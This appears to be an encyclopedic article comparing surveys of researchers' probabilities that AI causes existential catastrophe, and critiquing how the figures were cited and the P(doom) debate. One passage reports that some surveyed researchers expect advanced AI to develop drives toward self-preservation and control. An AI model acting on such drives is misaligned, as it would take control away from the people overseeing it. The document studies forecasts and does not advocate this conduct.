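Most readers who registered forecasts before publication expected lower answers to Q1 than the survey found. Of the six who forecast its median, five said between 5% and 15%, and the sixth said 64%. Forecasts for Q2 were more mixed, and one reader got its median of 30% exactly right. MichaelA expected a mean of 14% for Q1, with people at MIRI averaging 40% and everyone else 7%. MichaelA was right that MIRI's average would be much higher, but guessed too low for both groups. Another reader forecast the mean answers to both questions for each organisation, and was too low on all ten figures that could be checked. The largest miss was on Open Philanthropy's mean answer to Q2, which the reader expected to be 8% but was 35%. This reader thought their own relative optimism about the risk had affected the forecasts.

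## Comparison with other surveys, and how the figures have been cited

Bensinger's respondents saw more risk than respondents to earlier anonymous surveys. Surveys in 2008 and 2017 found medians of 5%, but they polled conference guests and machine-learning researchers in general, respectively. The gap between Bensinger's results and those of an August 2020 survey is harder to attribute to who was polled, because that survey went to much the same field as his. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran it and published it in June 2021, shortly after Bensinger's results came out.

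### The survey of August 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (a response rate of 56%, compared with 38% for Bensinger's survey). They mainly wanted to know what kind of catastrophe people expected, so they asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. They also asked how likely such a catastrophe was. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

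These figures should have been higher than the answers to Q2, because the question was broader. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes worse, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have had. Q2 covered only misalignment. Someone who answers 30% to Q2 should therefore answer at least 30% to the broader question, yet the median answer to that question was 10%.

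The gap is probably even wider. Assuming a catastrophe happened, the median respondent in 2020 gave three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%, and half of 10% is 5%. Medians can't strictly be multiplied like this, and some of the probability given to "other scenarios" may also have involved misalignment, but the figure to compare with Q2's 30% is likely between 5% and 10%.

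One of the three organisers discussed the difference with Bensinger in the comments under his results. MIRI's share of the replies is the explanation that can best be checked against the data. Of the people who named an employer, five out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one out of 43 in the other. Reducing MIRI's weight to its share in the other survey lowers the mean answer to Q2 among those 27 people from 37% to 29%, which closes more than half of the gap to 23%. It narrows the gap between the medians much less, as the third row of the table suggests.

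| Group | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey, any existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Q2, everyone | 43 | 30% | 40% |
| Q2, named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| Q2, FHI only | 10 | 15% | 27% |

Both surveys went to FHI, and the ten FHI respondents to Bensinger's survey gave answers much like those of the whole 2020 sample, so the mix of organisations plausibly explains much of the remaining difference. The 2020 survey left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added about eight smaller or less AGI-focused groups, such as the Partnership on AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Leaving out OpenAI can't have lowered the 2020 mean by much, since OpenAI's mean on Q2 was only 21%. It is impossible to tell from Bensinger's data whether the added groups lowered it, because he didn't survey them.

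The 2020 survey was also meant for people who had taken the time to form their own views about the risk, while Bensinger's was meant for anyone who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his survey reached more people who worked on alignment without thinking much about forecasts, and that the 2020 survey reached more people who had made a careful estimate but spent most of their time on something else, such as biosecurity. It isn't obvious which group should give higher numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–14 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about 20%, and people in ordinary technical AI research gave about 7%. In Bensinger's survey, the technical researchers gave the higher answers.

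Bensinger put more weight on the answer format. His survey had a blank for a number, whereas the 2020 survey had a list of 33 options, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of them were below 10% and only two above 90%, which he thought would make low answers look normal. On his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, though he doubted the order mattered much. The middle option was 20%, twice the median answer, so the list was less lopsided than it sounds. But answer formats can have enormous effects. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they gave a chance of 1 in some number.

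The wording may have shifted answers in the same direction. "Existential catastrophe" sounds worse than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, even if the two are supposed to mean the same thing. The organiser also suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition. Neither survey tried both phrases on the same people, so the effect can't be measured.

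Bensinger himself suggested that the forum argument might have anchored respondents, or that they might have wanted to please him. Anchoring could have pushed their answers up or down, since that argument centred on Carlsmith's figure of 5%. It is more natural to suspect a wish to please, because Bensinger removed respondents' names before he published the answers, so at least some people knew that he would see what they had written. He could have tested for this by having someone with no known view on AI risk send out half of the invitations.

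One reader, who had forecast the results, doubted that such effects could be large enough to explain the gap and still found it confusing. They thought the best explanation was either something distinctive about Bensinger's survey that they could not identify, or several small effects combined, including chance.

Chance could plausibly explain part of it. Outside MIRI, 14 of the people Bensinger used to test his 2017 prediction answered Q2, and ten of them gave more than 10%. If the true median for such people were 10%, the probability of ten or more answers above 10% in a random sample of 14 would be at most 9%. With the five MIRI respondents included, 15 of 19 gave more than 10%, and the probability falls to 1%.

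### Who has quoted the survey, and for what

Shah summarised the survey in the June 2021 issue of a newsletter on alignment research. Shah called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust", pointed to the many selection effects, and told readers not to link to the survey with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

People still quote the 30% figure. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, lists both medians under "AI safety researchers" on its *Polls and surveys* page. The entry repeats Shah's summary nearly word for word, including the remark about "huge variation", but omits the warning.

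The most prominent citation of the survey is in a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large AI training runs. He linked to the survey when he wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues", himself included, expect that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.

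Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building the AI, while Q2 includes the chance that nobody does. If misaligned superhuman AI is the only way for Q2 to come true, a person's probability of ruin given such an AI is their answer to Q2 divided by their probability that someone builds one. A respondent who gave the median answer of 30% would therefore think ruin more likely than not, given such an AI, only if they put the chance of someone building it below 60%. For someone who is nearly sure that people will build it, like the OpenAI researcher who put the chance of AGI at 94% and answered 2% to Q2, the two probabilities are almost the same.

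The other difference is that Yudkowsky wrote about death, while Bensinger asked about lost value. Some respondents counted futures in which everyone lives, so their answers are too high to use as estimates of the probability of extinction.

At least 12 of the 44 respondents gave Q2 more than 50%: all five from MIRI, one each from FHI and Berkeley, and five who named no employer. They thought ruin more likely than not even without Yudkowsky's condition, though whether a dozen counts as "many" is debatable. This was a minority view among respondents, but a reader of TIME could easily have taken it for the view of the field.

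Bensinger cited the survey in April 2023, in an essay on why machine-learning researchers seemed so calm about the risk. He wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at organisations he listed had given Q2 a double-digit probability. That figure holds only for the people who replied. If 40 of 44 respondents gave such an answer, the share among all 117 recipients could be anywhere from 34% to 97%. His list also included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and left out FHI, which more respondents had named than any other organisation.

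The figure also depends on the choice of statistic. Bensinger's test of his 2017 prediction used Q1 and counted only answers above 10%, which gave only 58%. Either choice is acceptable, and he used the double-digit cut-off in the same essay for a survey of machine-learning researchers, 48% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome.

A commenter objected that the citation lacked a caveat about selection, since people who choose to work on long-term AI at OpenAI or DeepMind are hardly typical. The commenter compared it to inferring that most philosophers believe in God because most philosophers of religion do. The comparison is a little unfair to Bensinger. He had given a separate figure for ordinary machine-learning researchers, and he based his main complaint on that figure, arguing that half the field saw a serious risk and did little about it.

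The commenter's other, more serious objection was that most machine-learning researchers distrust long abstract arguments and do not really have a probability of extinction in mind, so the number they enter in a survey is weak evidence of what they believe. This seems less likely to be true of Bensinger's respondents, who studied the subject for a living.

### Later surveys

The largest surveys since 2021 have gone to people who publish in machine learning. The research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace runs the series that produced the 2017 figures, wrote to about 20,000 of them in 2023 and received 2,778 replies. One version of the survey question asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a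 mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version.

The 5% median does not seem to be the result of researchers interested in the topic being more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, reports the same median among respondents who had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little". AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when the *FAQ* came out.

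The AI Impacts question resembles Q2 more than Q1, as it does not mention a shortage of research. It covers more causes than Q2, since it includes misuse, but fewer harms, since it excludes a future that people control but waste. Still, the difference between a median of 5% among thousands of machine-learning authors and 30% among a few dozen specialists is too large for wording alone to explain. The choice of respondents can also have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a poll that put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

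Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people disagree about what it covers. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how far they agreed with nine statements, so the results contain no probabilities to compare with the answers to Q1 or Q2.

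About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

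The respondents least worried about catastrophe also knew the least about the concepts behind that worry. Overall, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Field concluded that explaining the concepts would be the place to start. But a survey at one point in time can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or worried people read more about AI safety. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the findings mainly describe people who aren't safety researchers.

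Forecasters who follow AI closely give answers nearer to those in Bensinger's survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers people who tried to predict a year of AI progress, and loosely describes them as junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them saw a greater than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Bensinger's 2017 prediction used the same threshold, but this question assumes human-level AI is built and does not single out misalignment.

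The closest thing to a repeat of Bensinger's survey is a February 2026 poll, taken before a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

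These figures are very close to Q2's 30% and 40%, but the questions are too different to show that specialists' opinions had barely moved in five years. The 2026 question has a deadline and is not limited to AI, and at least one respondent included nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Disempowerment also does not always mean a loss of value. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that the future might still turn out well.

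Readers objected to the sample, as they had in 2021. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, had given them essays by leading members of the same circle, and had then presented the poll as what leaders in the field believe. This reader guessed that the circle represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another listed groups outside the circle that care about existential risk, among them MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaigners for a pause. A defender of the poll replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This reply weakens the claim that the essays influenced the answers, but doesn't address the objection to how attendees were selected.

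*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey that asked AI researchers about policy. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a view someone could hold whether their answer to Q2 was 5% or 90%.

### The argument over P(doom)

In 2023, Bensinger complained that arguments about AI on social media had become tribal, and drew a chart on which people could mark their probabilities for about a dozen separate claims. Several concerned AI that is better at science and engineering than the best human scientists, a definition that Field later borrowed. One claim was that such AI, if people build it, will disempower humanity within ten years. Another was that a universe colonised by AI after humanity's extinction would be about as good as one in which humanity had survived.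 Q2 in the 2021 survey combines questions like these into a single probability.

The chart produced no averages worth comparing with the survey's, because anyone could fill it in. It also showed that narrower claims can still be ambiguous. Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, answered that AI of this kind would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, reasoning that human scientists would have improved enough by 2100 to overtake it.

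In August 2025, *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, a post on LessWrong, collected Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting people to stop trading such numbers. He had five:

1. A useful probability depends on what people do about the risk.
2. Two people with the same number may have completely different pictures of what will happen.
3. The numbers are rough, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it.
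4. Most people have never had the training that would let them state such a number meaningfully.
5. In practice, the number works like an astrological sign.

He suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that a person thinks would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

The post's author agreed in part, and recalled the 2021 survey and the 2023 chart as more nuanced attempts at the same thing. The survey meets some of the objections. Q1, for instance, ties the probability to how much research people do. Because the answers were published anonymously, respondents also could not use them as badges. The comments confirm Yudkowsky's second point, since people who gave the same answer often had quite different futures in mind, but they also let readers see those differences, which a number alone would hide. The survey does not address the complaint about training. The author thought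 the chart too complicated for anything but an occasional survey on which people are willing to spend some effort.

Several people defended the numbers. One thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for someone's probability of an AI takeover, and "crazy" to discuss the risk without ever giving a bottom line, particularly for someone with views as firm as Yudkowsky's. This commenter disliked the term P(doom) because it can mean a takeover, extinction or the loss of all the future's value, which may have very different probabilities. Another asked why numbers should make thinking harder, since they are clearer than words and can be checked against each other for consistency. A third replied that a number summarizes someone's thoughts but conveys very little about how they arrived at it.

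Commenters also criticized Yudkowsky's replacement question. They asked whose policy he meant, and how low the chance of extinction had to be before a policy counted as preventing it. One compared it to asking people in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. This commenter thought it would be more useful to ask which policies would support peace, and how.

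The post's author had proposed at least separating the overall probability of doom from the probability if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques. A commenter predicted that this would only cause more confusion, because someone would quote the conditional number and someone else would mistake it for a forecast of what will happen. The link in TIME could have led readers to make the opposite mistake, because it pointed to unconditional answers as support for a conditional claim.

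The numbers are still in use. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger had commented on the wording of Bensinger's questions and by then led alignment science at Anthropic. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that such figures sound scientific but are not based on data. Shendruk also gave the end of Hubinger's ten-year period as 2030, about six years too early.
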